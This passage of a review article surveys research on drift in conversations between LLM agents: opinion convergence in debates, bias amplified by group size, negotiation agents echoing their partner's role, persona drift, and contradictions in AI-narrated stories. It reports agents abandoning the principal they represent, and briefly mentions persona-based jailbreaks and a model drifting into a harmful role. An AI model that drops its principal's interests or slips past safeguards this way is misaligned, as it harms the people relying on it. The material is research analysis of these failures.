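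Ko and Geiping also found the pattern with neutral discussants and in repeated runs, so assigned roles and chance are unlikely explanations. A different embedding model, which represents each message as 768 numbers, gave similar contractions for most pairs. For GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, for example, the contraction was 70.4 per cent, compared with 68.0 per cent under the original embedding model.

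These checks show that a model's position after 20 turns is fairly repeatable, but not that the model would stay there. The paper mostly uses the cautious term "attractor-like". Better tests would be to run debates for 100 turns, or to interrupt a debate with an unrelated message and check whether it returns to the same region.

### Agreement drift

Some drift may depend more on which side the partner takes than on who the partner is. In *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) put 100 agents in a network and gave each an opinion from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The agents debated the statement that the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Most runs used Llama 3.1, and some used Gemma 3.

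At each step, an agent debated a neighbour for up to three rounds. Its opinion then moved one point closer to the neighbour's if it accepted the neighbour's argument, or one point further away if it rejected it. The researchers also varied homophily, the tendency of agents to have neighbours who share their view.

Half the agents began by agreeing with a statement and half by disagreeing. A neutral process of persuasion should favour neither side, but the network moved to the agreeing side within 20 to 40 steps at every level of homophily except the highest, where agents met almost nobody from the other side and both camps survived. Cau and colleagues call the underlying bias "agreement drift". When agents with opposing views meet, they are more likely to move towards endorsing the statement than towards rejecting it.

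They distinguish this from sycophancy, in which a model adopts a user's stated belief. A sycophantic agent would yield to a partner on either side, whereas these agents yielded more readily to partners who endorsed the statement. A large initial majority could still outweigh this bias. When 70 per cent of the agents initially disagreed, disagreement remained the most common view, although the network never reached full consensus. When 90 per cent initially disagreed, the majority became even more dominant.

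Because the agents debated only one statement, however, the experiment can't separate a bias towards agreeing from a belief that the ship is the same. If they had debated the opposite statement, that the ship is a different one, agreement drift would have moved them towards endorsing it, whereas that belief would have moved them towards rejecting it.

The April 2026 version also had only one run per setting, and its rule that rejection pushes opinions apart could affect the outcome. In a later version, Cau and colleagues report repeated runs and describe Gemma's agents as largely static unless they knew their neighbours' opinions. So even within this design, how much opinions move depends on the model and on what its agents know.

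### From pairs to groups

The simplest way to extend results from pairs to groups is to assume that agents average each other's opinions. In the classic DeGroot model of consensus, every agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions, and the best-connected agents influence the result most. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) found that agents usually reached consensus, with disagreement shrinking exponentially, but the opinion they settled on differed from the one the DeGroot model predicted.

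Averaging also can't take a group outside the range of its starting opinions. If ten agents estimate a probability at between 30 and 50 per cent, no average of those estimates can be 70 per cent. However, *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that groups from some model families did leave their starting range. It attributes this to an anchor, a position that draws the agents toward it and can lie outside the range of their initial opinions. Such an anchor resembles the attractors of self-play, and it could not be detected from the agents' first statements alone.

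*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tested group size directly with a much simpler task. In each round of a naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and is not instructed to seek agreement across the whole group.

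Running thousands of agents for long periods would be expensive, so the researchers simulated groups from a model's word probabilities. They extracted the probability that the model would choose each word for each of the 1,365 possible memories. The simulations closely matched results from agents that called the model directly. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B on 11 pairs of words.

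Groups could strengthen or reverse an individual preference, or create one where single agents had none. For the words "her" and "his", the four models had nearly the same initial tendencies, but groups of 24 Qwen or Phi agents favoured "her" while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents favoured "his". Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more reversed that preference.

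Larger groups were also more predictable. GPT-4o agents began with no preference between "White" and "African". The share of runs that settled on "African" then rose with the size of the group:

| Agents in the group | Runs settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few early choices can decide the outcome by chance in a small group, but in a large group such accidents tend to cancel out, so a slight but consistent bias in how agents respond to their memories prevails. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test with three agents could therefore make a model look nearly neutral when a thousand agents would always choose the same word. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* describes how small biases are similarly amplified in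 more realistic tasks, including investment recommendations.

The naming game also allows a stricter test for attractors than the debates do. Flint and colleagues wrote equations for an infinitely large group and checked whether small departures from consensus would die out. In most cases, consensus on the favoured word was stable. For Llama with "less" and "more", consensus on either word was unstable, and large groups kept using both. The game shows how group size can matter, but it doesn't measure narrative drift because it has no story or assigned roles.

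Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, use a setup closer to the earlier debates, with newer models. They gave ten agents personas firmly for or against subsidies for electric vehicles. In each of 20 rounds, every agent wrote a statement, read the others' statements and answered six questions. The answers placed its stance on a scale from −1 to 1. In a control condition, the agents answered the questions without discussion.

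Without discussion, every agent from all five models tested kept its side for 20 rounds. With discussion, the results differed between models. The table shows the standard deviation of final opinions, where a high value means that the two camps stayed apart.

| Model | Final spread after discussion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 |
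| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 |

Only 60 per cent of the Claude Opus 5 agents were still on their assigned side at the end. The researchers call this alignment drift, and it is a form of persona drift. GPT-4.1's supporters instead became more extreme, moving from 0.67 to 0.91. So newer models don't necessarily hold an assigned position better than older ones.

The control matters because agents can also come to agree without influencing each other. In another condition, where agents had a wider mix of starting opinions and less firmly committed personas, Claude Opus 5's spread fell from 0.47 to 0.16 with discussion and to 0.14 without it. Without the control, researchers could have mistaken this for persuasion. Agents in the control also didn't write statements, so the drift in the firm personas could have come from reading other agents' arguments or from writing their own.

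The models ranked in a similar order on a second issue, the four-day working week. The broad patterns also persisted with 20 agents and 40 rounds, which suggests that a model's tendency to hold or abandon a position can carry over to a somewhat larger group. Flint and colleagues found changes over a much wider range of group sizes and in a different task, so the two results are compatible.

In these larger-group experiments by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, Cau and colleagues, and Flint and colleagues, every agent in a group ran on the same model, so the results can't show whether a model that dominates its partner in a debate would also dominate a mixed group. An experiment could test this by placing one Claude Haiku agent among nine GPT-4o mini agents, and then one GPT-4o mini agent among nine Claude Haiku agents.

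## Agents that take on their partner's role

In the debates, many agents gave up the side they had to defend. In a negotiation, an agent can go further and start speaking as its partner should, which is called echoing. In a Salesforce study from November 2025, Shekkizhar and colleagues measured how often this happens.

### A customer and a seller

In the hotel scenario, the customer agent books a room for a person who wants a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150 a night. It gains a point for every dollar below that limit, loses one for every dollar above, and earns further points for the bed and amenities. The hotel agent earns 10 points for a completed booking and a tenth of a point for each dollar of profit. It has tools for looking up and booking rooms, while the customer agent can save offers. The other domains are car sales, supply-chain purchasing and a medical consultation, which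 involves no payment.

The experiments used 22 versions of the customer agent, some of which were the same model at different reasoning settings. Pairing each version with three seller agents gave 66 configurations, and running each configuration at least ten times produced more than 2,500 conversations. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which now have successors.

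In one car sale, the customer agent began to speak as the dealer, and neither agent remarked on it. The seller, running on GPT-4o, offered a Toyota RAV4 for $35,500 and asked whether the customer wanted a backup camera for another $500. The customer, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, replied, "I can include the backup camera for you", and suggested keeping the total at $35,000. The seller called this a great deal and started the paperwork.

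The reversal saved the customer $1,000, because the seller had asked for $36,000 for the same package. Shekkizhar and colleagues say that echoing undermines an agent's objectives, and they note that deal values varied widely within a single set-up. That variation alone doesn't show that echoing made the deals worse.

### Detecting the switch

GPT-4o, acting as the judge, read each finished conversation and determined whether an agent had departed from its role, which agent had done so, and which message first showed the change. Its instructions for the hotel scenario listed warning signs, such as a customer agent that welcomes guests.

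To check the judge, AI researchers labelled a sample of conversations by the same criteria without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it in 91.1 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.822. Shekkizhar and colleagues give the sample size as 150, but 91.1 per cent of 150 is not a whole number. All the reported figures fit a sample of 90, with 30 conversations from each commercial domain. If the sample was 90, the judge flagged 45 conversations, and the reviewers confirmed 39 of them and found two that it had missed.

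On a separate sample, GPT-4o flagged echoing in 28 per cent of conversations, while three other judge models flagged it in 38 to 46 per cent. Shekkizhar and colleagues infer that their rates may be too low, but the human labels don't support this. If 39 in 45 flagged conversations and 2 in 45 unflagged ones are genuine cases, a flagged rate of 28 per cent implies a true rate of about 27 per cent.

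A conversation counts as echoing even if only one message shows it, so the rates include both brief slips and lasting reversals. In one conversation, after the hotel agent had booked the room, the customer agent repeated the confirmation and added, "We look forward to welcoming you". That slip came too late to affect the price. It would have been narrative drift only if the agents had then continued in the wrong roles.

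### How often agents echoed

In the commercial domains, echoing rates ranged from about 5 to 70 per cent, depending on the model and domain. Gemini 2.5 Flash had rates of 64 to 73 per cent in every domain, and GPT-5 had rates of 2 to 10 per cent. GPT-4o echoed in 58 per cent of car sales but only 17 per cent of supply-chain purchases. A small model could also have a low rate, as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 averaged 11.5 per cent.

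Rates were lower in the medical consultations, where most models never echoed. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, at 30 per cent. In one consultation, a patient agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash started interpreting its own test results and told the doctor that "your diabetes" might be poorly controlled.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before replying, echoed in 32.8 per cent of conversations on average, compared with 37.7 per cent for non-reasoning versions. The rate barely changed with the amount of reasoning, from 32.7 per cent at low effort to 32.8 per cent at medium and 32.9 per cent at high. In the reasoning that Shekkizhar and colleagues could read, the models rarely checked whether a reply suited their role.

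Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and its likelihood rose as conversations went on. But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so many agents were probably close to a deal by then. Confirming a purchase may prompt echoing at any point in a conversation, because that is when the seller's stock phrases appear. Delaying the same deal with unrelated talk would help separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of closing a sale.

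The researchers scored only the 93.2 per cent of conversations that ended in a completed task. The results therefore can't be used to tell whether echoing makes a deal more likely to fail. All the echoing they found was in completed conversations, so a company that tracked only completed sales could easily miss it. Leaving out the other conversations has a limited effect on the echoing rates. If 6.8 per cent of the reasoning models' runs were missing, their true average would be between 30.6 per cent (if none of the missing runs contained echoing) and 37.4 per cent (if all of them did).

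### Stronger prompts and structured replies

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried three versions of the role prompt. The shortest only named the role, the next described the customer's aims, and the strongest added that the agent represented the customer's interests alone and wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 64 and 73 per cent with all three, and results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

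The strongest hotel prompt specified whose interests the agent should serve, but not which role it should speak in. An explicit ban on speaking as hotel staff might work better. Other parts of the prompt could have encouraged the confusion by giving the customer agent "flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which a hotel would normally decide.

Changing the format of the replies worked better. The agent had to put a short description of its role in one field and its message in another, and the software passed only the message to the partner. This cut echoing to 9 per cent across 24 configurations of GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The test left out Gemini 2.5 because its models failed to combine tools with this format. The 9 per cent therefore can't be compared directly with the 32.8 per cent average, which includes the models most prone to echoing.

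The researchers also tried adding a reminder of the agent's identity to its earlier messages every few turns. This failed because the agent began copying the reminder into its new messages. In one case, a customer agent offered further help as if it were hotel staff, then added a line saying that it was a customer agent.

### Mistaking the partner for the client

Some echoing may begin when an agent misunderstands who its partner is. In its reasoning, one customer agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro referred to "the user", who wanted a room with Wi-Fi, and planned to report back to them. But the messages in the user's slot came from the hotel agent. If the model took the hotel agent for its client, confirming the booking and offering further help would make sense.

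*SPASM*, a 2026 framework for generating stable dialogues between agents with personas, targets this kind of confusion. One agent plays a client seeking help, and the other responds. The software keeps a neutral record of who wrote each message. Before an agent replies, the software rewrites the record from that agent's point of view, labelling that agent's messages "self" and the other's "partner" without changing the messages or their order.

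The comparison condition used an ordinary history with standard role labels. In one of these conversations, after a single piece of advice, a client worried about its finances asked its adviser, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Human readers checked a sample of 50 conversations in this condition for each pairing, and the table shows the share in which they found echoing.

| Client's model | With GPT-4o mini | With DeepSeek V3.2 | With Qwen-Plus |
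|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With the new labels, the readers found no echoing in any pairing. An LLM judge still flagged 3 to 24 per cent of these conversations, so the zero depends on the readers' judgment. Persona drift decreased but didn't disappear. The clients' answers about their emotions drifted less with all three models, but DeepSeek's answers about motivation didn't reliably improve.

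Relabelling may help less in other setups. In the Salesforce study, each agent already had its own history, with its own messages labelled "assistant", and echoing was still common. The large gain in *SPASM* could come from clearer labels, or from a baseline history whose labels didn't match the client's point of view.

### Earlier signs of persona drift

Two studies from 2024 had already found that agents' behaviour changes as they talk. Within eight rounds, the chatbots that Li and colleagues tested began to follow the instructions given to their partner instead of their own. Those instructions could be as arbitrary as answering joyfully, so the effect isn't limited to buyers and sellers.

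*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, by Choi and colleagues, compared nine models. Pairs of agents discussed 36 personal themes, such as friendship, regret and death, and answered psychological questionnaires after every 12 themes. Of 40 scales, 23 showed no significant change for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 6 for the 70B version and 7 for the 405B version. The researchers conclude that larger models drift more, although the two larger Llama models were about equally unstable.

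The transcripts suggest that larger models drifted more because they invented memories and feelings, which became part of the context for later answers. Smaller models more often replied that they were an AI, which gave them less of a personal story to change. Assigning a persona didn't reliably reduce drift. Depending on the type of persona, the number of stable scales rose from 7 to 10 or 16 for Llama 3.1 405B, but went from 5 to 2 or 6 for GPT-4o.

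### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) measures persona drift along a direction in a model's activity. To find it, Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They also recorded the models answering as themselves. The axis is the difference between a model's average activity in its default assistant persona and its average activity while fully playing the other roles.

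The drift described earlier, in conversations about therapy and the philosophy of AI, was only slight when the models helped with code or writing. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. So the model's position depended mainly on the kind of request it had just received, and drift could reverse. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B had agreed to play a broker of inside information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to its usual range and refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

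The researchers also tested a way to limit drift, called activation capping. When a model's activity falls below a chosen point on the axis, the software raises it back to that point. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent in tests that used personas to get around a model's safeguards, without lowering its scores on four ability benchmarks. The method requires access to a model's internals. The researchers tried it only on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and they simulated the user's side of most conversations.

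### Reminding an agent of its persona

Reminders do not require such access. *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, published in September 2026, compares the timing and content of reminders. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who was telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four LLM judges rated the student's latest behaviour on 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54. Across 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, scores began at about 27 and fell in every condition.

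| Reminder | Slowing of the later decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| Two sentences pointing back to the persona | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| The full persona text again | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| An instruction about the behaviours that had changed | 87% | 18.9 |

The ranges cover two ways of timing reminders. Some agents received them at three fixed points in each conversation. Others received one whenever the score had moved by more than about four points, which usually happened four or five times. Waiting for drift was not consistently better, perhaps because the correction came only after the behaviour had changed.

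Scheduled reminders had a brief effect. Scores stayed roughly level in the four turns after a reminder and fell by about five points in the stretches without one. Each reminder disappeared from the context after a single reply, so the agent again had only its original prompt to rely on. Dongre and colleagues, by contrast, describe reminders as shifting the level at which drift settles.

A separate model compared the student's 18 ratings with those from the first four turns and wrote the instructions about specific behaviours. These instructions had an advantage because the same 18 ratings also measured success. An agent could score well by displaying the listed symptoms without being a more believable student. No human readers checked the scores. The judges saw only the latest four messages, so some of the fall in scores may reflect a change of subject rather than a loss of persona.

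In all these studies the description of the role stayed fixed, whereas agents in some simulated towns can rewrite their own identities.

### Why agents change roles

One explanation is that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. A language model produces each new word by giving different weights, called attention, to the earlier words. Li and colleagues found that the share of attention LLaMA2-7B gave to the system prompt stayed roughly constant within each message but dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

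They then raised this share from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. For example, if k is 0.5, a share of 10 per cent becomes 32 per cent. With more attention on the prompt, the agents followed their instructions better but did worse on a general knowledge test. The improvement doesn't prove that lost attention caused the original drift.

Fading attention to the system prompt fits the late onset of echoing and the success of reminders. It also fits the benefit of the role field, which makes an agent restate its role in every reply. It doesn't explain why customer agents echoed more often than sellers, since both had a system prompt at the start of their context. It also can't explain the drift in *The Assistant Axis*, where the models had no system prompt.

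Training for the assistant's side of a conversation would explain the difference between customers and sellers. Developers train models to help a user, and a seller's job is closer to that than a customer's is. A customer agent that offers further help may be falling back on its training, and so may a simulated student whose symptoms fade. However, the comparison was uneven, because Shekkizhar and colleagues tested many customer models against three seller configurations, which they describe as low in echoing. Having every model play both roles would be a fairer test.

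In accommodation, an agent picks up its partner's language and behaviour. If the partner responds in kind, a small slip can grow. Accommodation best explains why Li and colleagues' chatbots adopted arbitrary instructions, and why a customer agent repeated a hotel's confirmation almost word for word. It also fits the finding in *SPASM* that echoing rates changed with the partner's model. But if accommodation were the only cause, sellers should start speaking like customers about as often as customers start speaking like sellers.

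In a sale, training and accommodation both push the customer agent towards the seller's role, which may be why echoing is so common there. They should also push a patient agent towards the doctor's role, yet most models stayed in the patient's role. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's clear authority keeps the agents in their roles, but they didn't test this.

The cause of echoing affects which remedy is likely to work. If attention to the role fades, repeating the role should help, as it did for the simulated students. If training is the main cause, activation capping could make echoing worse, because it would hold a customer agent closer to the helpful assistant it already tends to become.

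## Interactive stories that contradict themselves

An agent that narrates a story has to keep track of its own role and of the events, objects and characters it has introduced. This gets harder when another agent plays a character and can attempt anything. In NCP-Bench, a benchmark built by Ma and colleagues, one agent narrates a story taken from a film while another plays a character who keeps resisting the plot.

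### From a film to a checklist

The researchers chose 100 films, including *Alien*, *Toy Story* and *Casino Royale*, and assigned the player a character in each. Language models turned each plot synopsis into three lists, which human experts reviewed. The initial facts describe what the character knows at the start, including what hasn't happened yet. The plot steps follow the film's main events in order. The commitments are rules about how the plot may develop. Each film has, on average, about 17 facts, 15 plot steps and 12 commitments.

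Some commitments fix the order of events. In *Iron Man*, Tony Stark's captors must put him to work in their workshop before he secretly builds his armour. An invariant, such as the captors' ignorance of the armour project, must hold for part of the story. An achievement is something that must eventually happen, such as the player obtaining a piece of evidence. A run succeeds if the story reaches all its achievements without a conflict.

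Gemini 2.5 Flash plays the character. It receives only the story so far, and its prompt tells it to be a difficult player without stepping outside the story. It may accuse someone before there is evidence, or try to rush to the ending. The narrator receives the current facts, the commitments and the current plot step with every request. Its instructions prioritize advancing the plot step over granting what the player claims. The contradicted fact was usually in the narrator's prompt, so forgetting can't fully explain the contradiction.

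Gemini 2.5 Flash also checks each reply for three kinds of conflict. In a fact conflict, the reply contradicts a current fact. In a commitment conflict, it breaks a rule of the plot. In a player-input conflict, it ignores what the player tried to do. The narrator may block an action, but it has to acknowledge the attempt and explain the outcome. A second check re-examines any reported conflict to remove false alarms.

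A confirmed conflict ends the run. By then the text and the list of facts contain different versions of the story, so the checker would have no single version to compare later replies with. Stopping there also gives each run a clear point of failure.

### The vanishing attendant

According to the facts in one run of *Casino Royale*, an attendant was at her counter and a driver was nearby. The player, as James Bond, shouted and pointed them out to security. The narrator replied that the attendant had vanished "as if she were never there", and that the driver and his Jaguar were missing too.

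No event in the story had removed either of them, so the reply conflicted with the facts. It also undid the player's action, because Bond was now pointing at nobody. The narrator could have given the attendant's absence a cause by having the attendant slip through a staff door when Bond shouted.

### How long six models lasted

Each of six models narrated all 100 films, with a limit of 100 turns. A turn in this benchmark is one player input and the narrator's reply. All six models now have successors.

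| Narrator | Average turns | Plot progress | Commitments satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 13.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 5.2% |

GPT-5.2 lasted longest, with an average of 32.92 turns, but a minority of long runs raised that average, and only 42 per cent of its runs survived 20 turns. Of all 600 runs, 21 (3.5 per cent) reached turn 100 without an explicit conflict, and most of those still left some commitments unsatisfied.

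The next table shows the share of runs with each kind of conflict. One reply can contain several kinds, so a row can exceed 100 per cent.

| Narrator | Fact | Commitment | Player input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3 235B | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 66% | 54% | 11% |

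Fact conflicts were the most common kind for every model. The other columns are harder to compare because the first conflict ends the run. Kimi K2.5 rarely ignored the player, but with fewer than three turns per run, it had little opportunity to. GPT-5.2 avoided fact conflicts for longer, so it had more chances to fail in other ways. Its instruction to put the plot first may also have encouraged it to override the player.

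The checker seems to raise few false alarms. Human experts reviewed 100 final results for GPT-4o mini and disputed four, all borderline fact conflicts. Their review provides less evidence about contradictions that the checker missed earlier in a run.

### Consistency without progress

DeepSeek-V3.2 lasted about half as long as GPT-5.2 but got further through the plot. Each new event changes the facts and gives the narrator more to contradict, so a narrator can last longer by letting little happen. In *Iron Man*, GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns and completed one of 13 plot steps.

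The difference in progress is small in absolute terms. In a film with 15 steps, GPT-5.2 would complete about 1.5 on average and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 2.3. Progress scores also depend on the checker. GPT-4o mini scored 7.67, 10.57 or 16.64 per cent with three different checkers, although its rate of fact conflicts stayed between 60 and 67 per cent. The same checker scored all six narrators in the main results, but a lead of five percentage points is still weak evidence that DeepSeek-V3.2 is better at moving a plot forward.

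A human author who narrated *Iron Man* against the adversarial player showed that the two aims are compatible. The author completed all 13 steps in 19 turns without a conflict when trying to finish the story. When trying to last as long as possible, the same author reached turn 100 but completed only five steps. This pilot had only one person and one film, so it doesn't measure how well people usually do the task.

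A cooperative player made the task easier for GPT-4o mini, but fact conflicts and unmet achievements remained. With GPT-5.4 mini as the checker, average length rose from 22.16 to 46.08 turns, and the number of runs reaching turn 100 rose from 3 to 19. The share of runs with a fact conflict fell only from 60 to 56 per cent, but because the runs were more than twice as long, fact conflicts per turn fell by more than half. None of the cooperative runs satisfied every achievement, compared with two of the adversarial ones.

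Ma and colleagues also tested HiAgent, a system that adds a layered working memory to GPT-4o mini. Commitment conflicts fell from 26 to 4 per cent, but player-input conflicts rose from 13 to 38 per cent. They suggest that HiAgent's summaries kept the plot's obligations but lost the details of what the player had just done. Fact conflicts hardly changed, at 59 per cent. The researchers attribute the models' failures partly to having to reconstruct the state of the story from the conversation. That explanation is incomplete when the prompt already lists the current facts, because the models also have to use the list while writing.

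### EvoSpark: overwriting memories and placing characters

Designers of story generators have tried to prevent contradictions by changing what agents store and who controls the scene. *EvoSpark* (He, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which some agents play the characters and others plan the story, build its world and direct its scenes. The system is designed to prevent two failures.

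The first occurs when an agent keeps adding memories without removing any. If two characters become enemies after years of friendship, the agent may retrieve memories of both relationships and treat the other character as a friend in one scene and an enemy in the next. EvoSpark gives each character a profile of its current personality, goals and relationships. After an important event, the software compares the profile with what happened and overwrites whatever no longer applies. A separate log keeps the full history but doesn't feed directly into the character's decisions. This removes the conflict between old and new memories, but a mistaken update would replace a correct description.

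The second failure is losing track of where characters are. In a *Game of Thrones* example, Cersei Lannister turns to face a guard. In the next message she takes a document from him, and her eyes have supposedly never left Sansa Stark. To prevent this, one agent plans who should be where, and a director agent then gives each character a position, a posture and a direction to face.

EvoSpark also handles characters the model makes up. When a model names someone who isn't on the cast list, the director checks whether the name is a nickname for an existing character. If the character is new and fits the story, the software writes a profile and adds the character to the permanent cast.

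The main test used stories of 15 major events and 200,000 to 250,000 words. LLM judges compared EvoSpark's stories with those from three other systems, Open-Theatre, BookWorld and HoLLMwood. Eight human annotators scored a sample and agreed substantially with the judges (kappa between 0.62 and 0.76). EvoSpark won most comparisons when it ran on reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did worse with models that couldn't follow its many instructions. With Llama 3.3 70B, it won only 21.7 per cent of comparisons with HoLLMwood on stories adapted from existing works.

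He and colleagues then removed parts of the system. Removing the control of positions did the most damage. Removing the changing profiles mattered little in short comparisons, but the complete system's advantage grew between 1 and 10 events, as one would expect if outdated memories cause more trouble over time. The added control was slow, with a hundred turns taking 63.6 minutes, compared with 9.1 for HoLLMwood.

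These tests measure which stories the judges preferred, not how many contradictions remained. Judges can prefer a vivid story even if it puts a character in two places at once, so Ma and colleagues check individual facts instead of asking for a preference.

### StoryBox: events first, story later

In *StoryBox*, Chen, Pan and Li (2026) simulate a story's events first and write the story afterwards. They wanted to avoid the forced plots that can result from starting with an outline, and the loss of coherence in long generated stories. Character agents follow daily schedules in a simulated world, and the software logs each action with its time, place and participants. A storyteller agent then summarises the log, plans chapters, and writes each one using relevant events it retrieves and summaries of the earlier chapters.

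The log gives the storyteller a fixed account of events, whereas a narrator in NCP-Bench makes up events as it describes them. But the storyteller works mainly from summaries and selected events, so it can still lose or distort details.

StoryBox's finished stories averaged about 12,000 words. Chen and colleagues tested the system on 20 settings, listed in the extended version of *StoryBox* (2025). Each has a premise, a place and a cast. In one, a painter works in secret in a society that has banned art. An LLM judge and 78 human participants compared the results with stories from five other methods and ranked StoryBox first overall. Two of the five were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 without any added system. Their stories averaged only about 1,000 words, so those comparisons partly measure length. The judges assessed plot and character development, among other criteria, but did not count contradictions.

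Overall story quality rose clearly between one and seven simulated days and then levelled off, while the amount of computation roughly doubled with each increase in duration. Chen and colleagues suggest that too many events may make it harder for the storyteller to combine them.

### Summaries compared with a record of the story

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, counted contradictions in stories written by a single agent. In their comparison system, the agent rewrites a summary after every chapter, and facts can change unnoticed between versions. Their system, NSTAgent, keeps separate entries for each character's current state, past events and promises to the reader, such as an unexplained clue. The agent can also search earlier chapters and correct them.

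With GPT-5.6 Luna, the two methods performed about equally in stories of 10,000 words, with 6.7 contradictions per 10,000 words for the summary and 6.8 for the record. At 100,000 words, the rate was 9.4 for the summary and 7.2 for the record. The judge checked only about the last 10,000 words of each story against everything before them, because judges missed many errors when they had to find every one in a very long text.

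In a test with DeepSeek V4 Flash at 20,000 words, removing the record raised contradictions from 8.4 to 9.4 per 10,000 words, and removing access to earlier chapters raised them to 9.8. A good record therefore doesn't fully replace the original text, particularly for exact details. StoryBox's storyteller and EvoSpark's characters may have the same problem when they work from summaries.

### Three adventurers and a cellar full of rats

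In *Towards LLM-Agents That Play Dungeons & Dragons Using Iterative Prompting* (Joshi, Ajmeri and O'Hara, 2025), three player agents and a game master had to tell a story together about dealing with rats in a brewery's cellar. All four agents ran on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The players began with separate goals and one prompt describing the setting.

The players often failed to establish a shared account at all. In an early example, one player went down to the cellar while the other two sat at food stalls in a different city. The researchers gave the group a common goal and removed the name of the brewery's city, because the name seemed to prompt such inventions. Players then appeared in a café and on a boat, and one took out a laptop, although the setting was meant to be medieval. After another revision, a player's ship was sailing away from Somalia.

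The later prompts specified the fantasy setting, put everyone in the brewery and limited the cast. They also divided the information among the players' shared memories, the opening scene and the game master's facts. The third player's actions that fitted the story rose from 0.25 to 7.4 per run, averaged over the middle half of runs, and its disruptive actions fell from 2.75 to 0.1.

The improvement was uneven. In ten repeats with the final prompts, the first player made 3 disruptive actions per run, up from 2.25 under the original prompt, although the number of fitting actions also rose. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers labelled the transcripts by hand and ran each condition at most ten times. The examples are better evidence than the figures that agents need an explicit common starting point.

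Joshi and colleagues also suspect that agreeable agents spread each other's inventions. If one player mentions a message from a lighthouse and another starts to investigate it, the message becomes part of the game. Their experiment didn't test this separately, but it did show that an invention can stall a story without contradicting it. An innkeeper and a brewmaster who weren't in the plan began arguing in circles about the rats.

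### Errors and welcome surprises

Departing from the script can also make a story more interesting. StoryBox deliberately makes characters abandon their schedules or start conflicts at random. Removing this feature hurt the stories more than any other change Chen and colleagues tested, especially in creativity and character development. These surprises don't make the story contradict itself, because the log records them as events that happened.

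EvoSpark applies a similar principle to made-up characters. Introducing someone outside the cast list breaks an instruction, but the character can stay if it fits what readers already know. The laptop in the medieval brewery would fail that test, whereas the innkeeper might pass while contributing little to the story. Consistency alone therefore can't determine whether an invention is worth keeping. Ma and colleagues likewise call consistency necessary but not sufficient for a good story.

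Fact conflicts and commitment conflicts also look different to a reader. A fact conflict contradicts what the agents have already established, whereas breaking a commitment can spoil a plan while leaving the story coherent. In a run of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, Indiana Jones revealed his fear of snakes in the temple, before the scene the plot had reserved for it. Someone who had never seen the film would probably notice nothing wrong, but a game designer who needed the later scene to be a surprise would have reason to object.

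Even a fact conflict may start a mystery. A reader might enjoy wondering how the attendant in *Casino Royale* disappeared, if the story eventually explains it. NCP-Bench doesn't allow for this, because the reply that changes a fact must also explain the change, and the prompt limits replies to 150 words. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Lost in Stories* that their benchmark of long generated stories has the same problem, because it can't distinguish a surprise ending or delayed explanation from an error.

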